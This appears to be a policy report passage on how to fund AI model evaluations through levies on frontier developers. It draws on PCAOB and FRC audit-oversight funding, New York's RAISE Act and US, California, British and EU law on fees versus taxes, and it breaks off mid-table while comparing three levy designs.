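An audit fee reflects the work the audit takes, while spending on buildings and chips is only loosely related to the work of testing a model. At $2 million each, $160 million would pay for 80 evaluations, and there may not be enough qualified people to do them. If developers cut their building programmes by half, the fund would lose half its income even if they released just as many models. It would be safer to set the budget each year and cap what any developer owes at 0.05%.

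That limit uses the same percentage as the EU's but would still allow much larger levies. A company with $100 billion in capital spending and $20 billion in profit could owe up to $50 million under a cap based on spending, but only $10 million under one based on profit.

### Losses, open weights and foreign developers

A cap based on profit would be a mistake for frontier AI, because a developer can spend billions on training while making a loss. Under the EU's formula, a company that spent more on building larger models might contribute less to testing them. A developer that can raise billions from investors can presumably afford a few million for evaluations. If a legislature wants to protect smaller companies, it could limit the charge to a percentage of revenue or let them pay in instalments.

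Open-weight developers may earn little from a model that other companies run and sell, so a levy based on revenue would charge them less than their influence might justify. They also can't recall a model after release, which makes testing it beforehand especially valuable. A levy based on compute or the number of models would cover them more reliably.

It could also give a large bill to a university or charity with no sales revenue to pay it. The law could reduce such a bill without cancelling the test, since the fund can pay to evaluate a model even if its developer contributes very little. Another company that downloads the model and trains it much further should itself become liable for the levy once it crosses the threshold.

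Kalkar and colleagues propose eventually extending the charge to companies that deploy or use AI but don't develop frontier models. This makes sense if the fund also begins to test their products. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort patients could reasonably contribute to testing in hospitals, but it has no obvious reason to pay for tests of whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon.

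Foreign developers can be liable in the same way as domestic ones if the charge depends on doing business in a market. The EU's list of very large services includes services run by Chinese and Canadian companies as well as American and European ones. The EU sent the bill for TikTok's fee to its Irish company, with a copy to its Chinese parent, ByteDance. Collection is much harder when a foreign developer has no local office and only publishes its weights online, because officials have no assets to seize or service to suspend.

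A developer could reduce a charge on domestic compute by training abroad, although the resulting model would be just as dangerous at home. Charging for worldwide compute would avoid this, but if several countries each charged for testing the same model, its developer would pay for much the same work several times. To prevent that, governments could accept one another's test results and credit the developer for what it had already paid.

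### What "pro rata" leaves open in New York

New York will have to make many of these choices before it sends out its first bills under the RAISE Act, because section 1428 requires "pro rata shares" without naming a base. In the four-developer example, the invented Developer C would owe $31,000 of every $1 million in costs if billed by capital spending, $47,000 by revenue and $400,000 by training compute, and officials could describe any of these as a pro rata share.

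The version of the section published by the New York State Senate does not require officials to publish a formula. It also does not specify whether the figures should be worldwide or limited to New York, which year's accounts to use, or how to treat a developer that becomes liable partway through the year.

It does give officials a way to collect the information they need. A developer's disclosure statement must contain whatever the state's oversight office requires, so the office could probably ask for revenue or compute figures. But the statements are two years apart, and a company's share of the industry could change a great deal in that time, so annual bills would need annual figures.

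The EU's law was much more precise, since it named users as the base, and the Commission still lost in court over where it had set out the method for counting them. New York's courts apply different rules, but a developer would have a similar complaint if it first learned of the method from an unexpectedly large bill. Officials could avoid much of the argument by publishing a draft formula with sample bills and letting developers comment before the first payments are due.

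## How levies fund audit oversight in the United States and Britain

American listed companies pay a compulsory levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit them. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor directly. The levy is therefore a useful precedent for collecting money from an industry, but not for a pool that pays evaluators. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does similar work, partly with money that companies have no legal duty to pay.

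### What happened when auditors funded their own overseer

Before 2002, the American accounting profession largely supervised itself. Audit firms reviewed one another's work, and their dues paid for a private body, the Public Oversight Board, to monitor the reviews. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), its power to set its own budget assured its independence.

That power had little effect in practice. The SEC had asked the board to carry out special reviews of whether audit firms were following the rules on independence from their clients. On 3 May 2000, the section of the accountants' professional body whose members paid the dues refused to fund these reviews. The five largest firms then agreed to narrower ones, but 21 months later the board still hadn't been able to carry them out.

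In January 2002 the board voted to disband. The immediate cause was the SEC chairman's plan for a new regulatory system, which he had announced without consulting the board, but the board also blamed the firms' refusal to pay. Companies could also refuse to pay into a voluntary AI fund.

The energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved years of misleading accounts. The Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill that became the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), records that witnesses overwhelmingly wanted guaranteed funding for a new oversight board. Several said earlier attempts at oversight had run into trouble when contributors withheld money.

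Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in July 2002 and made listed companies pay most of its costs through an "accounting support fee". Audit firms pay only smaller fees for registration and annual reports, so they can no longer stop an inspection by refusing to fund it.

### From budget to invoice

The PCAOB sets its budget each year, but the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the cycle for the 2026 budget. In March 2025 the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans, and the SEC replied with guidance. The PCAOB then submitted a preliminary budget, which SEC staff reviewed and commented on in November. The PCAOB adopted a final version on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. Once the SEC has approved the budget and fee, the PCAOB can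 divide the fee and send invoices.

By law, the PCAOB's total fee cannot exceed the costs it may recover through that fee. *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025* (Bramwell, 2024) and *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) give the budget totals for 2025 and 2026. The PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

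| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7m | $362.1m | $350m, awaiting SEC approval |
| Total fee | $374.9m | $306.0m | Awaiting SEC approval |
| Listed companies and funds | $346.1m | $280.3m | |
| Broker-dealers | $28.8m | $25.7m | |

The fee fell by 18.4% in 2026, about twice as fast as the budget, presumably because the PCAOB had unspent money to use first.

The PCAOB divides most of the fee according to market value. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company pays if its shares were worth more than $75 million on average over the previous calendar year. An investment fund pays if it was worth more than $500 million, but only 10% of its value counts when its share of the fee is calculated. The lower weight seems fair because a fund mostly holds shares and bonds and is simpler to audit than an operating business.

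Suppose the companies and funds that pay have a combined value of $70 trillion, after the reduction for funds. (The total is an assumption, chosen to make the sums easy.) A company worth $100 billion would then owe:

**$280.3 million × $100 billion ÷ $70 trillion = about $400,000**

The levy is roughly $4,000 for each $1 billion of a company's market value, so a company worth $100 million would owe $400. A fund worth $1 billion would also owe $400.

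The largest companies supply most of the money. When the first bills went out, just under two-thirds of more than 8,500 companies owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 owed 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. But no single company's share is big enough to give it much power over the PCAOB. In the example, even a company worth $3 trillion would owe about $12 million, or 4% of the fee. By contrast, in the four-developer example, Alphabet would supply over 60% of an AI fund if officials divided the cost in proportion to total revenue.

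Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, joined the system after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act put their auditors under the PCAOB. Many have no publicly traded shares, so the PCAOB uses "tentative net capital" instead of market value. This is roughly a firm's readily available capital before deductions for the risk that its investments lose value. Only firms whose tentative net capital averages more than $5 million pay, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. An AI levy could also use different measures for different kinds of developer, though officials would first have to decide how much each group should pay in total.

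### A sanction that uses the auditor

A company has 30 days to pay its invoice, after which interest accrues at 6% a year. On a $400,000 bill, that is $24,000 a year, which would matter little to a company worth $100 billion.

The stronger sanction is that a company's auditor may not sign a clean audit opinion while the company has an overdue bill. Listed companies need audited accounts to meet their legal duties and to raise money from investors, so few would risk losing a clean opinion over the fee. To confirm payment, the auditor can rely on the company's word, ask the PCAOB or check a public list of companies that have paid. Non-payment also breaks the law, and the PCAOB can report it to the SEC.

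A company can challenge its bill within 60 days, and its auditor may sign while the challenge is pending. A company that urgently needs to file its accounts can use an exception once per bill. The PCAOB does not enforce the ban over debts below $50.

An AI law could borrow this sanction, but it should block only favourable reports, or the model's release. The American rule blocks a clean opinion but still lets an auditor issue a critical one. If an AI law blocked all reports on a developer that had not paid the levy, a developer expecting a bad report could suppress it by not paying.

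### Who still pays the auditor

The accounting support fee funds a body that inspects evaluators, the second of the three uses of a levy described at the start. The PCAOB collects $306 million, which is small compared with the well over $10 billion a year that American listed companies pay their auditors directly.

Sarbanes-Oxley made a company's audit committee, a group of board members independent of management, responsible for appointing the auditor and setting its pay. This makes it harder for a finance director to threaten the auditor, but the auditor's income still comes from the company it audits.

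The Senate Banking Committee conceded that there was "arguably an inherent conflict" in a company paying for its own audit, but it considered consulting a more substantial threat. Figures at the time showed that accounting firms earned $2.69 from other services for every $1 of audit fees, so an auditor could lose far more than the audit by upsetting a client. Congress banned auditors from selling several of these services to companies they audited, but let companies keep paying for their own audits.

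The old Public Oversight Board had proposed an arrangement closer to a pool, in which its successor would have charged listed companies and used its own staff to review audit firms with more than 100 listed clients. For smaller firms, the new body would have chosen and paid other accounting firms to do the reviews, and each reviewer would have addressed its report to the new body as its client. Even this plan would have pooled payments only for reviews of auditors, not for the audits themselves. Congress instead told the PCAOB to inspect firms of all sizes, every year for those with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest.

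### Have the inspections improved audits?

The best evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections have made audits somewhat better, even though companies still pay their auditors. If so, an inspectorate for AI could be worth having whether or not a legislature also creates a pooled fund.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why auditors who merely reported more problems would also have clients with cleaner accounts.

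Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's profit announcements after the company came under the new oversight system, presumably because they trusted the numbers more. Companies came under the system at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end. The test is well designed, but it measures how much investors trusted the numbers rather than how accurate the numbers were.

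The PCAOB's inspection results look much less encouraging. In *Twenty Years, Forty %?*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) questioned what two decades of inspections had achieved when inspectors still expected to find problems in about 40% of the audits they reviewed. The rate across all inspected firms rose to 46% for 2023 and fell to 39% for 2024, while the rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% to 20%.

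These percentages are a poor measure of whether inspections work. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the results do not represent audits in general. A deficiency usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence for its opinion, and the company's accounts may still be correct. The rate can also rise because inspectors have become stricter. An AI inspectorate should examine a random sample each year to track changes over time, as well as the cases it considers riskiest.

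Auditors have also cheated on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. It came from people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left to join KPMG. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised some of the files for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. The episode suggests that KPMG's staff took inspections seriously, but not in the way Congress intended. Any body that back-checks AI evaluators would need to keep its choice of cases secret and limit how soon its staff could go to work for those evaluators.

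### The attempt to abolish the board

The PCAOB's guaranteed funding did not protect it from an attempt in Congress to abolish it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC and ended the fee that funds it. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this part of the bill broke the rules for budget legislation that can pass by a simple majority, so senators removed it.

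SEC chairman Paul Atkins then asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to step down, according to Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply*, and she left in July 2025. By July 2026, Demetrios Logothetis was chairman (Cohn, 2026, in *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). The SEC appoints the board's members. Sarbanes-Oxley originally let the SEC dismiss them only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

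Atkins also used the budget to challenge PCAOB board members' pay. He had voted against the 2008 budget over their pay, and in July 2025 he announced that the SEC would look at it again. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the board then cut its chair's salary by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42%. Congress had allowed the PCAOB to match private-sector pay so that it could recruit experts, but the SEC must approve the budget that funds those salaries.

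Atkins (2026) supported the reduced budget in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, saying that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Courts use their own tests to tell fees from taxes, but the remark shows how a levy's critics can present cuts as relief for the companies that pay it.

Politics was not the only reason for the cuts, since the PCAOB had spent an average of over 7% less than its budget since 2018, as Christina Ho, then a board member, pointed out. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the 2026 budget was 9.4% below the 2025 budget but only 3.7% below estimated 2025 spending. An AI fund that regularly budgeted for more than it could spend would be similarly easy to attack.

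Enforcement provides stronger evidence that leadership mattered more than money. The PCAOB's approved budget rose by 3.9% in 2025, but the board completed only 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51 the year before. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, and that most of the year's cases ended before Williams left. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the PCAOB finalised 73% of the 33 actions that concerned the performance of an audit in the first half of the year. A lack of money cannot explain this slowdown, though some slowdown is normal when leaders change.

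The PCAOB's new leaders have proposed withdrawing some quality-control rules from 2024, including one that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems for ensuring good audits (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 the PCAOB was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

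The levy probably gave the PCAOB some protection. The PCAOB expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. The SEC, whose spending Congress controls through yearly appropriations, had lost 15% of its staff since early 2025, and about 40% of those in the office responsible for accounting. The comparison is imperfect because the PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, and much of the SEC's loss came from buyouts and job cuts across the federal government.

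Although the PCAOB is private and its money comes from companies rather than taxpayers, the White House budget office treats its budget as subject to sequestration, an automatic restriction on federal spending. For 2026, the PCAOB had to set aside 5.7%, or $20.6 million. It got back the $22.8 million it had set aside in 2025, so sequestration mainly delays its use of the money by a year.

### Britain's mixture of duty and consent

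The FRC sets British standards for auditing and corporate governance, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. Several groups fund it, but only some of them are legally required to pay.

Audit firms pay for much of the FRC's audit regulation through their professional bodies, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Under company law, a professional body needs official recognition to supervise auditors, and in return it must help fund the FRC's oversight.

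Companies pay a separate "preparers levy", so called because they prepare the accounts that auditors check. The FRC requests it from listed companies, companies on the London Stock Exchange's junior market, and private companies with a turnover of £500 million or more. A listed company's bill starts at a minimum charge and rises with its market value. Insurers and large pension schemes help fund the FRC's work on standards for actuaries, who calculate, for example, the cost of future pensions.

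The preparers levy is voluntary. A 2004 law allows ministers to make it compulsory, but they have not used that power, just as they went almost 20 years without using their power over the gambling levy. The threat of compulsion helps explain why companies pay, but it works only while they believe ministers would carry it out.

The government ordered a review of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) after Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after its auditor, KPMG, had approved its accounts. Sir John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, led the review. In December 2018 he recommended replacing the FRC with a stronger regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, funded by a statutory levy. The new regulator would have had powers and an income set out in law, whereas the FRC relied partly on the goodwill of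 the companies whose accounts it reviewed.

Successive governments accepted most of this but did not pass the necessary law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the government promised a draft audit reform bill. Ministers dropped it in January 2026 to avoid new costs for business. The preparers levy therefore remained voluntary, and the new regulator was not created.

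By autumn the government had turned to corporate reporting, promising changes that would reduce compliance costs (Prickett, 2026, in *U.K. promises corporate reporting reforms will slash compliance costs*). In December ICAEW warned that the changes would succeed only if they encouraged investment without weakening trust in British business (Umesh, 2026, in *Corporate reporting reforms must protect business trust, ICAEW warns*).

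Voluntary funding has evidently not prevented the FRC from doing routine work. Its annual review of audit quality, published in July, combined inspections of individual audits with assessments of the systems that firms use to manage quality (FRC, 2026). The funding arrangement would face a harder test if a group of large companies stopped paying after an unwelcome investigation and the FRC had to ask ministers for help.

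### Stability, coverage and control

| | PCAOB | FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty to pay | Legal duty | None for the preparers levy |
| Private companies | Not charged, apart from broker-dealers | Charged above £500 million in turnover |
| If a company refuses | Interest, and no clean audit opinion | Ministers could make the levy compulsory |
| Who controls the budget | The board, subject to SEC approval | The FRC, under a government department's oversight |
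| Who hires and pays a company's auditor | The company | The company |

The American system provides a more secure income from year to year, because companies cannot refuse to pay. But it gives one outside body, the SEC, control over both the budget and the board's membership. When the SEC's leadership changed in 2025, the PCAOB's leadership changed within months. An AI levy would be safer if different people approved the budget and appointed the fund's leaders, and if by law those leaders could be dismissed only for serious misconduct. After the 2010 ruling, an American legislature would have to design the limit on dismissal carefully.

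Britain's coverage would suit AI better because the dangers of an AI model do not depend on whether its developer has sold shares to the public. The American system can leave out private companies because its purpose is to protect people who buy shares on public markets. Under an American-style levy on market value, OpenAI could owe nothing while its shares were not publicly traded. A British-style charge would include it on the basis of its turnover.

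Both systems let companies choose and pay their own auditors. In a letter accompanying his review, Kingman suggested a limited exception that would let the regulator appoint a company's auditor in cases such as when an audit had serious problems, the company and its auditor had parted early, or many shareholders had voted against the company's choice. Ministers did not adopt the idea. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator appoint the new evaluator when a developer dismissed one soon after a critical report, which is when the developer's control over hiring is most harmful.

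## Securing legal authority: when a levy counts as a fee and when as a tax

A fee generally pays for work a government does for a particular payer or because of that payer, while a tax raises money for the public. The distinction affects who can impose a levy on AI developers and how many legislators must vote for it. A regulator can often set a fee under an ordinary law, but must keep it close to the cost of the work. Legislators can set a tax without regard to cost, though some constitutions require a special majority. Tax revenue usually goes to the treasury unless a law reserves it for a specific purpose.

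An evaluation levy could count as a fee or a tax. Testing a model protects the public, but it also gives the developer evidence that its product is safe to sell. Courts weigh these benefits differently across jurisdictions, so a levy that would be a lawful fee in one might need a tax vote in another.

### When an agency relies on a general power to charge

In 1970 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, began charging cable television companies 30 cents per subscriber per year. It had calculated that overseeing cable cost $1,145,400 a year, and it expected the charge to raise almost exactly that. The companies would typically pay about 0.5% of their subscription income.

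The FCC had no specific power to recover these costs, so it relied on the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which lets any federal agency charge for its services. A trade association sued and won. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn. v. United States* (1974) defines a fee as payment for a benefit that the payer receives through a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence, and does not share with the rest of society. The Court assumed that some of the FCC's work benefited the public by protecting viewers, so the FCC could not charge the companies for all of it.

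In a companion case about the power industry, the U.S. Supreme Court limited charges under the 1952 law to identifiable recipients of a measurable service. Appeals courts later eased this limit. In *Mississippi Power & Light v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), for example, the court let the commission recover the full cost of a specific service even though the public also benefited.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, therefore could not use the 1952 law to divide its whole budget among developers. It might be able to charge for an evaluation that a developer needed to get a model approved. Developers would have to apply for such approval under the MONITOR Act, which would require it before release. A surprise investigation after an incident would be much harder to describe as a service the developer had requested.

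The 1974 rulings interpreted a statute that did not clearly authorise full cost recovery, and they did not prevent Congress from authorising it. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately that he had no doubt Congress could allow annual charges of this sort.

### How much Congress must decide for itself

In 1986, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of two pipeline safety programmes from pipeline operators. The Secretary set a charge of $6.41 a mile for pipelines carrying hazardous liquids. Mid-America Pipeline paid its bill of $53,023.52 under protest and sued, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress could not delegate its taxing power without giving much stricter instructions than usual.

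A district judge agreed with the company. The whole programme cost less than $10 million a year, but the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* reports that the Justice Department considered the ruling a threat to federal user fees in general.

In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a charge on pipeline operators that funded federal safety regulation. The justices declined to decide whether the charge was a fee or a tax, because Congress must meet the same standard for both. It has to give the agency enough guidance for a court to tell whether the agency has followed the law. The Court read its 1974 decisions in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* and *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Co.* to mean only that Congress must state clearly when it wants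 regulated firms to pay for work that benefits the public.

The pipeline law easily survived the legal challenge because it gave the Secretary little discretion. He could charge only operators covered by the two safety laws and spend the money only on administering those laws. He had to base fees on pipeline miles, revenue, or miles weighted by the volume carried, and could not set them case by case. Total fees could not exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the work. An AI law could copy most of this by naming the liable developers, listing the permitted levy bases and limiting the total.

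Congress can also leave an agency much more freedom. Since 1996 it has required telecommunications carriers to contribute to a Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' total expected revenue, and each carrier owes that percentage of its own expected revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, and the nonprofit Consumers' Research asked the FCC to set it at zero because Congress had never fixed a rate or a maximum.

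In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The statute requires contributions "sufficient" to support the programmes, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum, since the FCC may not raise more than the programmes need. The majority also pointed out that requiring a numerical limit would endanger other laws, including those under which the Federal Reserve Board and the main regulator of national banks charge the banks they oversee.

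This helps anyone drafting an AI levy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government charge fees "sufficient to offset" the cost of registering developers, which is nearly the same wording as in the FCC's statute. But "sufficient" limited the FCC only because Congress had also described whom the subsidies were for and which kinds of service they could cover. A law that required developers to pay whatever was sufficient for "AI safety" would set no real limit. The law would need to specify which models the fund should test and for which dangers, though it could let officials update the tests as the technology changed.

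Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent for a definite limit, such as a tax rate. Adding a maximum to an AI levy would therefore be an easy way to protect it in case the Court later adopts that view, and would also reassure developers about their bills.

### Letting a private body run the fund

Consumers' Research also objected to the role of the private, nonprofit company that manages the Universal Service Fund. An association of carriers owns this company, which estimates the fund's costs, bills the carriers and distributes the money. The challengers said that the FCC had in effect let the company decide how much carriers must pay.

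The U.S. Supreme Court majority disagreed because the FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and makes the final decision on its estimates. The Court contrasted this with a 1936 case in which it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry.

A private fund administrator for AI would have a strong legal basis if it proposed a budget that a regulator could change. Letting the largest developers set binding charges for smaller rivals would be much more like the coal case. A law could still have a private body choose the evaluators, but a developer might object if that body could also block a model's release without review by a government official.

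### Where the bill starts and where the money goes

The US Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a charge that convicted criminals had to pay, mostly into a fund for crime victims. It held that a law that creates a programme and raises money to support it is generally not a revenue bill. The Court said this might not apply if the people paying had nothing to do with the programme.

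A levy on frontier developers to pay for testing frontier models would probably meet this test, so it could start in the Senate, where Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. But the House can refuse to consider a Senate bill that it regards as raising revenue, even if a court would disagree. Sponsors would avoid the problem by putting the levy in a House bill.

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires federal officials to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury unless another statute provides otherwise, and the Constitution prohibits spending from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. A regulator that collected $50 million under a clause that only authorized it to charge fees could therefore lack authority to spend the money on an evaluator.

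Congress can grant that authority in different ways. The pipeline law let the Secretary spend the fees only as far as Congress had approved in advance in appropriation Acts. The Great American AI Act draft would have let CAISI spend its fees without yearly approval. The Supreme Court accepted a standing arrangement of this general kind in 2024, when it upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. It held that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and authorise spending for stated purposes.

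### California's two-thirds vote

Whether a levy counts as a fee or a tax matters far more in California. Since voters approved Proposition 13 in 1978, the legislature has needed a two-thirds vote in each house to raise state taxes, but it can create a regulatory fee with a simple majority.

In *Sinclair Paint v. State Board of Equalization* (1997), a paint manufacturer challenged a charge on companies whose products had contributed to lead pollution. The charge funded a programme to identify and help children at risk of lead poisoning. The California Supreme Court held that this could be a fee even though the companies got no service in return, because the state may make firms pay to reduce the harm their products cause. The total could not exceed the reasonable cost of the programme, and each company's charge had to be reasonably related to the harm its products caused.

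Under that test, a levy to prevent harm from AI would probably have counted as a fee. Voters changed the rules in 2010 with Proposition 26, which business groups supported partly to reverse the effect of the *Sinclair* decision. Any charge the state imposes is now a tax unless it fits a listed exception. One exception covers the reasonable regulatory costs of issuing licences and carrying out "investigations, inspections, and audits", which describes much of what an evaluation fund would do.

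The state has to prove that an exception applies. It must show that it collects no more than it needs and that each payer's share of the cost bears a fair or reasonable relationship to that payer's burdens on, or benefits from, the work. The share probably doesn't have to match those burdens or benefits exactly. In *California Farm Bureau Federation v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2011), which concerned older water fees, the California Supreme Court considered whether charges were proportionate for the payers as a group rather than for each one.

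The choice of base could therefore turn a fee into a tax. In the earlier four-developer example, a levy on total revenue would charge Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, $31.3 million, although its own evaluations cost $8 million. California could much more easily defend a charge based on the number and complexity of models. If supporters could get a two-thirds vote, it would no longer matter whether the levy was a fee or a tax.

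### New York's power to bill the firms it regulates

New York's Department of Financial Services charges banks and insurers for the cost of regulating them, but it can do so only where legislators have given it the power. When it adopted its first rules for virtual currency companies in 2015, the Financial Services Law had no provision for charging them, according to Markets Media's *NY aims to collect supervisory costs from virtual currency firms*. Legislators added one in the state budget of April 2022. The department then proposed billing each company five times a year, with amounts based on its size, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*.

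The RAISE Act avoids this delay because section 1428 expressly requires the department to assess large frontier developers. The department can also make rules "as needed" to carry out the Act (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It could therefore put its billing formula in a regulation and avoid the kind of mistake that made the European Commission lose its court case over the platform fee.

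New York's courts also limit what an agency can call a fee. In *Jewish Reconstructionist Synagogue v. Village of Roslyn Harbor* (1976), the state's highest court rejected a village's open-ended practice of charging planning applicants for its costs. It held that fees must be reasonably necessary to the job the statute gives the authority, and that a fee that funds general government is an unauthorised tax. The case concerned a village rather than a state department with an express power to bill, but an AI developer would probably cite it.

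DWT describes the RAISE charge as a share of the new oversight office's operating expenses, but section 1428 refers to the cost of administering the obligations in the Act, which could be smaller if the office took on other work. That cost might include occasional checks by outside specialists, but a standing programme to evaluate every new model would be harder to justify because the Act does not require developers to undergo such evaluations. It is similarly unclear whether the charge can cover the attorney general's new AI enforcement unit, which is outside the department and will also enforce other laws.

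The RAISE Act as a whole has looked vulnerable to federal challenge since before New York's governor signed it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might sue over the Act, and DWT called the Act a possible prime target.

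No challenge to the assessments had emerged by mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and mentions no lawsuit. The department cannot send bills until section 1428 takes effect in January, so developers have no amount to dispute yet. The federal government would probably challenge the Act's main duties, on which the charge depends, rather than the charge itself.

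The federal Tax Injunction Act generally keeps challenges to state taxes out of federal district courts if the state's own courts offer an adequate remedy. If the assessment counts as a tax, a developer challenging only the charge would therefore normally have to sue in New York's courts, but if it is a fee, the developer could try a federal court. The restriction does not apply when the federal government sues.

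### Britain: statutory power, then Treasury permission

British ministers cannot impose a charge without Parliament's authority, even on a company that has agreed to pay. During and after the First World War, the government's Food Controller would license a dairy company to buy milk only if it paid twopence a gallon. The company agreed but later refused to pay, and the House of Lords ruled in 1922 that the charge was unlawful because no statute permitted it. A minister who approved AI models only for developers that joined a "voluntary" evaluation fund could face the same objection.

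*Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook for public bodies, makes full cost the normal basis for a charge. A department that wants to charge more needs clear authority from Parliament, because the extra money is likely to count as taxation. It also needs the Treasury's consent to keep and spend the income, which otherwise goes to the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account.

The Office for National Statistics separately classifies payments for the national accounts, following international rules under which a tax is compulsory and gives the payer nothing specific in return. A licence fee can count as payment for a service if the regulator does real work for it, such as checking that equipment is safe, and the price is not out of all proportion to the cost. The statisticians classify a payment by how it works, whatever its name, and treat several levies on electricity suppliers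 that subsidise renewable power as taxes.

This classification affects the politics of a levy but does not make it unlawful. If the statisticians classify an AI levy as a tax, the money counts towards the national tax burden and the evaluations count as public spending. The Treasury then has more reason to control the fund's size. A bill that imposes a tax also needs a separate House of Commons resolution, which only a minister can propose, so a backbench MP could not create the levy without the government's help.

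### The European Union: one government can block a tax

Most EU rules for the single market, including the AI Act, rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such laws need the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Article 114 does not apply to "fiscal provisions", so common rules on taxes generally need every government's agreement under other articles, and Parliament can only give an opinion.

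A few governments can therefore stop an EU tax on technology companies. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax on some digital revenue, but a small group of countries, including Ireland and Sweden, blocked it. The supervisory fee for large platforms, by contrast, became law through the ordinary legislative procedure as part of the Digital Services Act.

The treaties do not define "fiscal provisions", so lawyers have to argue from a charge's purpose and design. A charge that raises money for wider aims looks more like a tax, while one that covers the cost of regulating the payer looks like part of the regulation. For example, EU law already makes pharmaceutical companies pay the European Medicines Agency for assessing their products, and the agency passes some of the money to the national authorities that do much of the work.

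Pooling the money can raise legal problems even when the charge itself does not. In 2014 the EU used an ordinary law to make banks contribute to a fund for dealing with failing banks. But partly because of German legal doubts, governments signed a separate treaty to transfer the money into a common fund and share it across countries. An AI fund that developers paid directly, rather than through national governments, would avoid some of that difficulty.

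### Comparing three designs

The same four developers can illustrate how these tests apply. Suppose a legislature is considering three charges:

- **Own cost:** each developer pays for its own four evaluations, at $2 million each.
- **Shared fund:** developers divide the whole $50 million budget in proportion to AI revenue.
- **Compute and research:** developers pay $900,000 for each of the 100 units of training compute they use between them, which raises $90 million. The fund keeps $50 million and the other $40 million pays for general research on AI safety.

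The table shows the bill for Developer C, the invented specialist that trains most heavily, and the likely legal position in each place. The legal positions are predictions, since no court has considered a levy like these.

| | Own cost | Shared fund | Compute and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer C's bill | $8m | $15m | $36m |
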